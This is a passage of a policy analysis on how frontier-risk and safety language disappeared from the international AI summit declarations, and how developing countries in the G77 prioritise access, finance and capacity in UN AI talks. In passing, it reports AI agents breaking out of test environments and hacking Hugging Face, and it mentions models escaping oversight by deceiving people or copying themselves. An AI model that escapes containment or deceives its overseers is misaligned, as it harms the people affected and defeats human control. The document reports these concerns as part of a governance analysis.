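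*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains the two main texts from the May 2024 summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that presented safety, innovation and inclusivity together. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement with the most specific language on frontier risk in the summit series. The ministers described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

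Ten members of the G77, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed that ministerial statement, but China did not. The ten governments therefore accepted a detailed text on frontier risk in 2024.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris text does not mention these thresholds. Velasco and colleagues called the series of AI meetings an "improvised sequence of summits". Each host starts again, so work such as the thresholds can get lost, whereas unfinished items in the climate talks carry over.

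The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a near-final draft of the Paris text. Signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", mainly disinformation. Their first priority was to make AI more accessible and reduce digital divides.

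In New Delhi, "Secure and Trusted AI" was one of seven themes. According to *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), signatories valued secure and trustworthy AI because it builds trust and increases the technology's benefits. They thought it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" but did not say what these were.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What the summit started |
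|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | An international science report, the UK AI Safety Institute and a plan for testing models |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (27 and the EU for the ministers' statement) | A planned network of safety institutes and safety commitments by companies |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | A platform for public-interest AI, and observatories on energy and jobs |
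| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund on the list published with the text | Voluntary charters, repositories and guides on access, use, skills and trust |

Counts of the last two groups vary by a few countries. Digital Watch's *AI adoption and jobs debated at India summit* later put the New Delhi count at 91, probably because governments kept joining.

### Counting the words

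Two published counts show references to safety falling to zero over four summits, though they differ widely for the first two. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counted 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives 82, 38, 6 and 0 for the words "safety" and "safe".

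The larger numbers come from adding documents together. At Seoul, the leaders' declaration uses "safe" or "safety" 12 times and the ministers' statement uses them 26 times, for a total of 38. Adding the two documents also reproduces his Seoul figures for "risk" (26) and "frontier" (15). For Bletchley he lists only the declaration, but it is far too short to contain 82 such words, so he probably included the chair's summary and a separate statement on testing. For Paris, the single main statement accounts for his whole total. The fall in safety mentions from 82 to 6 is therefore partly due to a fall in the number of documents counted.

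His table also shows no words beginning with "open" in the New Delhi declaration, although the declaration recommends "Open-source AI applications" where appropriate. Elsewhere on the same page, he praises the declaration for embracing open AI resources.

The new count below uses one main text per summit, which for Seoul is the leaders' declaration. It includes section headings but excludes titles, footnotes and lists of signatories. The count for "safety" includes "safe" but not "safeguards", and the count for "access" includes "accessible" and "accessibility". The Paris column uses the draft of 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, but its totals for "safety", "risk" and "frontier" match Sunil Abraham's totals for Paris.

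| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Safe" or "safety" | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Access" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| "Developing countries" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues found two more references in the Seoul declaration. They don't say how they counted, but they may have included "safe" in the title and "safeguards" in the eighth paragraph, which would explain the difference.

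Counts like these are crude. The 26 uses of "safety" in the Seoul ministers' statement include a reference to "social safety nets", which is unrelated to AI safety. The Seoul leaders' declaration is also much shorter than Bletchley's, so it used "safety" more often for its length. But the New Delhi counts are low however they are adjusted, and "frontier" had already disappeared by the Paris summit.

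The New Delhi declaration mentions neither developing countries nor "capacity building". It refers to access for "all countries", and signatories mostly "take note of" the initiatives it lists, which in diplomatic language commits them to nothing. It includes no sum of money, no deadline and no duty on any particular state. Even compared with the $100 billion climate goal, this is a small gain for anyone who wanted computing power.

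### What New Delhi produced

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the initiative closest to a demand of developing countries. It is a framework for wider access to basic AI resources, such as computing power and data, and for innovation suited to local needs. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it. That is fewer than a third of those that signed the declaration, even though the charter is voluntary.

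The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. It could be useful for safety by giving governments without their own testing institutes a place to start. That will depend on what people contribute, which the declaration does not specify.

A third initiative, the Global AI Impact Commons, collects examples of AI that has already worked. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. In their essay on the commons for the Carnegie India collection, Mittal and Singh warned that it will need permanent staff and funding, and suggested that it include failures as well as successes. Mittal and Singh were not outside observers, since Carnegie India advised the working group behind the commons.

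Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised two things:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity
- to test their systems better in languages and cultures that current evaluations neglect

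Both are worth having. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but not in a less common language is a safety problem, so better language testing could also improve safety. But both are very different from what companies promised at Seoul. According to Sunil Abraham, companies agreed there to define intolerable risks, test for them before and after release, and withhold any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. The Seoul and New Delhi commitments both have "frontier" in their names, but in New Delhi the word referred to the companies signing rather than to the danger.

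Around the summit, companies announced large investments in India, mostly in data centres. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment boost at $200 billion. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them over periods of up to about ten years, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. These investments may be very good for India, but they offered little to other developing countries, such as Mozambique.

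### What is left of the safety work

Much of the early summits' safety work continues outside the declarations. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), all the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio led this work, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and a 2026 edition followed. The main texts from Paris and New Delhi do not mention the report.

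The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test models, and other governments followed. Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed it the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Singh and colleagues, the emphasis also shifted towards national security and technical standards. The institutes still test for cyber and biological threats, the two dangers that most worried the Bletchley signatories.

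These bodies grew out of a much smaller group than the one that attended the summits. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a plan for governments and companies to test new models together. Ten countries and the EU backed it at Bletchley, and the same group signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Singapore was its only G77 member. The group said it would look to help developing countries build their own testing capacity.

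The summits' original concern with safety was treated differently in different parts of the process. In the declarations, it first got less space (sidelining) and then remained only as "trust" that would help people adopt AI (absorption). The technical work moved to national institutes and an expert report, which looks more like a forum shift, although the move began while safety was still the main subject. Some of the more ambitious ideas now have no obvious forum. Participants at Bletchley had discussed putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and requiring proof that a model is safe before its release. The chair promised that later summits would return to these ideas, but the declaration signed in New Delhi uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

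### Who had reason to change the subject

There are two changes to explain: the disappearance of frontier risk and the rise of access. They need not have the same cause.

The first change became obvious at the Paris summit, which France hosted and called an "AI Action Summit". On the eve of the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussions on risk had been sidelined. The summit statement's priorities included "industrial recovery and development". France is a rich G7 democracy with AI companies to promote, so it did not need pressure from developing countries to emphasize investment over catastrophic risk. But India co-chaired the summit, and no public record shows what each government contributed.

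The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. Vice President JD Vance argued for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that European regulation could hold back innovation. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation to New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) reported. The United States still signed the New Delhi declaration, as well as a separate one with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

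The United States could support wider access to AI while pursuing its own exports, provided that access meant buying. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes how American officials used the meeting to promote exports of the country's AI, with finance from several government agencies and a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps to help countries use it.

Other rich countries had moved in the same direction. The UK did not sign in Paris because, it said, the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. It then signed the New Delhi text, which has even less on global governance, though it does mention security. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, partly to cut bureaucracy. The G7 had written a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, but its leaders' 2025 statement at Kananaskis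 in Canada was about "AI for prosperity" and dealt mostly with adoption. All seven members signed the New Delhi text.

AI companies also had much to gain. Publishing usage data and testing in more languages are cheaper than promising to withhold a product, and testing in more languages helps a company sell to more people. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry, called the New Delhi agenda "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today. Her comment shows that the companies liked the result, but not that they wrote it. The same companies had accepted much stronger commitments in Seoul when governments asked for them.

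India's aims are the best documented, because its government announced them. It wanted to shift the discussion from who builds the most capable model to how AI could reach farmers, patients and students. It chose the summit's themes, ran its seven working groups, and presented the meeting as the Global South's turn to set priorities. These aims are the only serious explanation for why mentions of access rose from one to eight. But they don't explain why "safety" was deleted, and India had signed the detailed Seoul ministers' statement less than two years before.

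### How "safety" left the New Delhi text

Safety language was common in the summit's preparations. India, Brazil and Japan co-chaired one of the seven working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI", which met in Chennai in December 2025. Singh and colleagues report that this group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI in the Global South. The declaration instead has a "Trusted AI Commons".

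EU officials circulated a draft of the declaration on 10 February 2026, nine days before the signing (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). That draft already has the new name and does not contain "safety". Almost all the later changes were to grammar and spelling, such as replacing "In complimentarily with" with "In complementarity with". The new name and the removal of "safety" therefore cannot have resulted from a deal at the summit or from Kratsios's speech on 20 February, although American officials could have made the same point privately weeks earlier.

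The EU document describes its draft as "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. Comparing the two might settle the matter, but the earlier one does not seem to be public. No published account appears to name the government that removed the word.

India's declaration also lacks "inclusive" and "human rights", though both are in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. The working group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became a section on "Access for Social Empowerment", just as "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". A host that spoke for the Global South had no obvious reason to object to "inclusion". Five months later, at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that his country wanted AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).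 India evidently had no general objection to "safe" or "inclusive", though its own declaration uses neither word.

The United States is a more likely source of those objections. Its government had removed "safety" from the name of its institute and was hostile to domestic programmes with "inclusion" in their titles. China and Russia, however, might have objected to "human rights". India, the host, said it wanted as many signatures as possible, which would help explain why the text left out the words that different countries most disliked. In eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), the Indian IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw explained the late release by saying, "We are just trying to maximise the number."

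This evidence is circumstantial and fits at least three explanations. American officials may have asked for the change. India may have guessed what they would accept and made the change unprompted. Or Indian officials may have thought "trusted" suited a summit about adoption better than "safety" did. Singh and colleagues come closest to an answer when they describe India as "not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". That phrase suggests India gave up the word without much resistance, but it leaves open whether there was any dispute over it.

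### Whether any bloc negotiated as a bloc

The published record of the four summits shows no joint proposal or shared spokesperson from any group of developing countries, and no complaints about such a group from opposing countries. Evidence like this should exist if the G77 or a smaller bloc had changed the summit agenda as developing countries changed the climate talks.

The list of signatories that India published with the New Delhi declaration includes about 40 of the G77's 134 members and only 12 of Africa's 54 states. Uruguay, this year's G77 chair, is not on it, and neither are South Africa and Nigeria, though Nigeria co-chaired the working group on inclusion. A few of the missing countries may have joined later. All 27 EU members are on the list, and the EU signed separately as well. The only clear sign of any bloc coordinating on the text is that the Council of the EU circulated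 the draft to a working party of member states, although nobody has shown that the EU changed it.

Individual developing countries did help lead working groups. Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the group on access to AI resources, the Philippines and Rwanda co-chaired the one on skills, and Indonesia and the Netherlands co-chaired the one on economic development. These governments could influence what their groups proposed, but they held their roles at the invitation of India, which chose the groups and chaired all of them.

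The summits' rules help explain why. Unlike a climate decision, a summit declaration does not need every country's agreement. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, as the United States and the UK did in Paris, and the others go ahead. A country's leverage therefore depends on how much the host would mind its absence. A second American refusal would have been the main news story of India's summit, while few newspapers noticed that Uruguay was missing. A country can also sign without taking much part. China signed India's declaration, but one participant described Chinese participation as almost nonexistent, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

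India could fairly claim to raise the concerns of developing countries, and many of them probably welcomed this. But nothing suggests that they had given India a mandate or agreed on a position for it to defend. Their joint positions on AI are in the records of the UN, where the G77 does negotiate as a group.

The most defensible reading is that India, as host, put access at the centre, and that frontier risk was left out because the governments that had championed it stopped insisting on it. The UK, the United States and France had done most to put safety into the summit texts in 2023 and 2024. If they had still wanted it in February 2026, India would have had to choose between leaving safety out and getting their signatures, and India plainly valued signatures. A leaked early draft with tracked changes could overturn this reading, as could testimony that India or a group of developing countries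 asked for the deletion over American or European objections.

### Plans for Geneva in June 2027

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the next UN Global Dialogue. The Swiss government announced the outline in August 2026. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported that the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and that the two priorities are using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly. The budget is about six million francs, and the government has said that sponsors must have no influence.

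The second priority is broad enough to include frontier risk or leave it out. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, has named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats that governments should recognise. None of these is the loss of control that worried the signatories at Bletchley. Rösti also wants the summit to stress participation by everyone, including developing countries, so access is likely to stay on the agenda.

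Rösti does not seem eager for strong rules. He said in July that international governance of AI is positive if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). That position should make it easier to get an American signature.

In the Carnegie India collection, Tejas Bharadwaj proposed that Switzerland start talks on an institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would independently audit AI models for the whole world, including countries and start-ups that cannot afford their own audits. The August outline did not include this plan, but the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN for ten years, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims.

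## What developing countries ask for in the UN's AI talks, and what they say about frontier risk

The Group of 77 (G77) negotiates as a bloc in the UN's talks on AI, which no group of developing countries did at the AI summits. The G77 wants computing power, training, technology and money, and it calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". As a group, it has said very little about frontier risk.

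Its members say more when they speak individually. Nigeria has dismissed some of the alarm about AI as "paranoia", while Pakistan and Barbados take the danger seriously but want a say in who controls the safeguards.

### How governments built the UN track

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, adopted in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, adopted in July, on capacity building, which means help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to develop, use and govern AI. Even the American resolution presented safety as a way to make AI useful for development, so the UN's AI talks combined safety and development from the start.

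That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, and decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that they also asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance capacity building.

Negotiators took eight months to settle the details. Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks, and Kenya spoke for the G77. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, in August 2025. When it joined the consensus, the Group of 77 (2025) named capacity building first among the priorities it would not compromise on.

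The Group of 77 (G77) got only part of what it wanted. In February 2025 it proposed a panel organised like the IPCC, with a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states (Group of 77, 2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity (UN News, 2026). The G77 also wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations, but the first session produced only a summary by its two co-chairs.

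The Group of 77's proposals for the panel emphasised AI's benefits. In January 2025, the group wanted the panel to help states take advantage of AI's opportunities (Group of 77, 2025). A month later, it suggested five topics under "opportunities", two under "governance" and one under "risks", which was "potential risks of emerging systems". The list was open-ended, but it was much more specific about opportunities than about risks.

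The Dialogue's official purpose is also about development. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss AI governance with a view to advancing the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) and closing digital divides. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists safe and trustworthy AI as one of several themes. Frontier risk was the reason for the Bletchley summit, but at the Dialogue it has only ever been part of one theme, so developing countries did not have to push it aside.

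### What the G77 asks for

The G77's fullest list of demands comes from a preparatory meeting in New York on 8 May 2026, where Uruguay spoke for the group. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for:

- affordable and non-discriminatory access to data, computing power and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt
- technology transfer on fair terms
- adequate and predictable finance
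- capacity building that recipient countries direct themselves, and that supports institutions and research as well as training
- AI systems that work in more languages
- an effective voice in setting AI standards, with the UN at the centre

A month earlier, the Group of 77 (2026) had commented on the Dialogue's draft programme. It accepted the proposed themes but wanted more about finance, development, jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. It also asked for travel support and for sessions that did not overlap, because many of its delegations are small. It did not ask for more or less discussion of safety.

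BRICS foreign ministers made a similar demand in September 2025, calling for globally representative AI governance under the UN, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

In May the G77 objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology, a position that could conflict directly with efforts to contain frontier risk. In April it had wanted the Dialogue to consider "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's phrase for sanctions that states adopt without the Security Council. One government could see a rule that keeps advanced chips or models out of some countries as a safety measure, while another could see it as an obstacle to development.

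That demand suits some members more than others. The group also speaks for China, which has faced American controls on advanced chips since 2022, and Cuba and Iran are under American sanctions. Poorer members have their own reasons to complain about access, so all of them can support the same wording. Oil exporters and poor countries similarly shared the fairness argument in the climate talks.

The financial demand is milder than in the climate talks. In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) said finance and technology should come "in particular from developed to developing countries", but it has welcomed voluntary options and has not named a sum. The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" appears in none of seven G77 statements on the UN's AI talks between January 2025 and July 2026. Two civil society networks from the Global South did ask governments to apply that principle to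 AI, in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

### A fund without pledges

A group of UN advisers proposed a global AI fund in 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Secretary-General, António Guterres, set out the options in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Those in the lowest tier have little computing power, few specialists and unreliable electricity. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

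Private investors are unlikely to fill the gap in the two lowest tiers, because the returns are too low for the risk. Guterres suggested a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and paid for by domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid. That would be enough for a country to adapt existing models to its own needs, but not to train a frontier system.

In a September 2025 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on a fund. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he gave a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal in November, and no government or company appears to have announced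 a pledge.

An equal split of $3 billion among the G77's 134 members would give each about $22 million, roughly what the loss and damage fund provisionally set aside for Nepal after one flood. Each share might pay for a national AI centre and some training, but not much computing power.

The UN has made more progress with a network for exchanging expertise, which needs less new money. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it.

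The G77 has supported the fund but has not threatened to withhold anything if the fund fails. It came closest to issue linkage in its July statement at the Dialogue, where it called transparency, accountability and human oversight "essential" but said that countries must have concrete support to put them into practice (Group of 77, 2026).

### Chinese and American offers of access

Developing countries can also seek access outside the UN. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, where China plans to base the organisation. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. It is separate from the G77, and even if all 29 signatories belong to the G77, they are fewer than a quarter of its members.

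The published accounts of the signing are vague about who joined. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which policy specialists noted that few African countries and no Western ones had taken part. Some considered it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The discussion's rules kept speakers anonymous, so their interests are hard to judge. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) names the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand among those at the conference, but attending did not make their countries members.

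The same specialists suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. People can download, adapt and run an open model themselves, which is valuable to a university with little money. Releasing models openly also makes some frontier risks harder to manage, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copies.

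The United States has its own initiative, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Argentina, Chile, El Salvador and Panama, all members of the G77, joined in June 2026. El Salvador joined less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue.

Access that depends on another government can be interrupted. Tanner and colleagues reported that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Some firms had turned to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or less affordable.

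### What the Geneva Dialogue agreed on

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The dialogue had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and oversight.

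The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In it they identified four areas of emerging convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces and which amount to the following:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
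3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Three of the Dialogue's four themes have an obvious counterpart in this list, but safe, secure and trustworthy AI does not. None of the four areas listed mentions frontier systems, dangerous capabilities or loss of human control.

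According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, a civil society group had asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, among them a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The areas of convergence contain no such ban. The recurring themes in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* are divides, capacity, rights, children and cooperation, which are much the same as the four areas.

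This omission is only limited evidence of indifference, because the co-chairs were listing points of agreement and would have left out a subject that delegates discussed at length but disagreed about. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) makes the related point that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder.

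Like developing countries, the American representative had other priorities, and spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Guterres, however, listed safety first among his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

The consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion. The published result also doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, though the G77's statements suggest that much of the support for capacity building came from developing countries.

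### How the G77 read the Scientific Panel's report

The Scientific Panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covered both unequal access and the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its members found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

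They also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. They argued that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its work.

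At the Dialogue, the G77 welcomed the report for confirming "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries". It cited the findings on concentrated computing power and unequal capacity, but not those on control. This omission is the best single piece of evidence that the group gives frontier risk a low priority, because the panel it had helped to create had already raised the subject.

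The G77 does talk about other risks. In May it spoke of "profound risks" and said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with "systemic risks". On this point it favours stricter rules than the New Delhi declaration does. But the harms it named were mainly bias, exclusion, surveillance, manipulation and the loss of linguistic diversity. None of the seven statements mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape human control.

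A joint statement can also leave out what some of the group's members think. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, notes that the G77's July statement did not mention human rights, though Uruguay's own statement did. Uruguay also delivered the group's statement. It evidently cared about human rights but either could not get them into the common text or did not try. Some members could have had the same difficulty with frontier risk.

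The three scholars found that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that both suited the UN's mandate and might produce commitments. In their view, the statements offered very little on which forum should prevent AI development from threatening peace and security.

### What governments said in September 2026

Frontier risk was harder to ignore by the time leaders met at the General Assembly in September. The Scientific Panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

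*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects short extracts from the speeches. The table gives the main point of seven of them.

| Country | Main point on AI |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI must not give a few countries or companies control over access |
| Nigeria | AI can transform health, education, farming and government as well as war |
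| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models and decide how to use them |
| DR Congo | The digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide" |
| Barbados | Every state must have the chance to shape the rules |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules |
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access |

In these extracts, only Pakistan and Nigeria responded directly to the argument for slowing or restricting AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier development seriously but warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." His objection would still make sense if every warning about frontier AI were true, because allowing only a few companies to build the strongest systems would force everyone else to buy from them or do without.

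Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was more dismissive. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. But in 2024 Nigeria had signed the Seoul ministers' statement on frontier risk. One sentence from a speech isn't enough to show whether the government has changed its mind, or whether it will accept a warning but not a rule that might slow its own use of AI.

DR Congo was the most explicit about what it wanted from the UN. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the Global Dialogue and the proposed fund, and linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other minerals. South Africa's foreign minister also linked AI to Africa's minerals. Both countries thus presented themselves as suppliers to the AI industry as well as recipients of help.

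Argentina, another G77 member, opposed regulating AI in advance, but for different reasons. President Javier Milei objected to giving governments power over what people can create, and he promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that use AI agents. His position is much closer to the American one than to the G77's call for more than voluntary measures.

The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting and argued that AI was making dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios repeated the American opposition to global governance that he had expressed in New Delhi. Even at this meeting on frontier risk, DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, was concerned with who writes the standards. She said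 developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

### The Finnish and Norwegian call, and the Bridgetown summit

Two days before that meeting, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In it, they ask for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and propose exploring an international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the call at launch. Jahangir and Hendrix do not name them, so the figure is poor evidence of support among developing countries.

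Barbados co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, nine months after governments in New Delhi signed a declaration without the word "safety". More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Prime Minister Mia Mottley told them that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people.

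Mottley also agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She called this "a condition of the sale". These are a buyer's demands about frontier AI. A kill switch could protect Barbados from a faulty system that its own banks use, but it could not stop a system running in another country from attacking those banks, so a small state would still need international rules.

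According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. The summit's Call to Action asked for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

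Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Not everyone in Bridgetown necessarily endorsed the call, but the meeting shows that a developing country can put frontier risk and access on the same programme without treating either as a distraction from the other.

At the summit, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for every country to apply these measures. He wanted member states to develop the framework within a year, but he cannot make them begin talks, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

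### Rejection, low priority or distrust of the remedy

In its published statements, the G77 has not tried to remove frontier risk from agendas or texts. If developing countries rejected the subject, some of them would probably have tried. In April the group accepted a programme that included safe AI, and ten of its members had signed the detailed Seoul statement. Nigeria's speech comes closest to rejecting frontier risk, but it is only one speech, and Nigeria was one of the ten that signed at Seoul.

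Low priority better explains what the G77 says as a bloc. The group has been precise about computing power and finance, and vague or silent about the dangers that worried the signatories at Bletchley. For many members with small delegations, this is a reasonable focus, because a safer frontier model benefits every country, whoever negotiates for it, while a local computing centre mainly benefits the country that gets one. Mitigation and adaptation differed in a similar way in the climate talks.

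But Dar's warning about gatekeeping and Mottley's demand for a kill switch were both about who would control frontier AI, so priority doesn't explain them. DR Congo and South Africa complained more broadly that others write the rules. The delay to Fable 5 gave such governments a practical reason for concern, because it showed that Washington can hold up a product people in other countries hope to use.

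These two explanations would lead to different negotiations. If a government merely cares more about development, it might accept a safety text in return for computing power. If it distrusts the people in charge of the safeguards, it might also insist on a role in testing models or deciding which ones to restrict.

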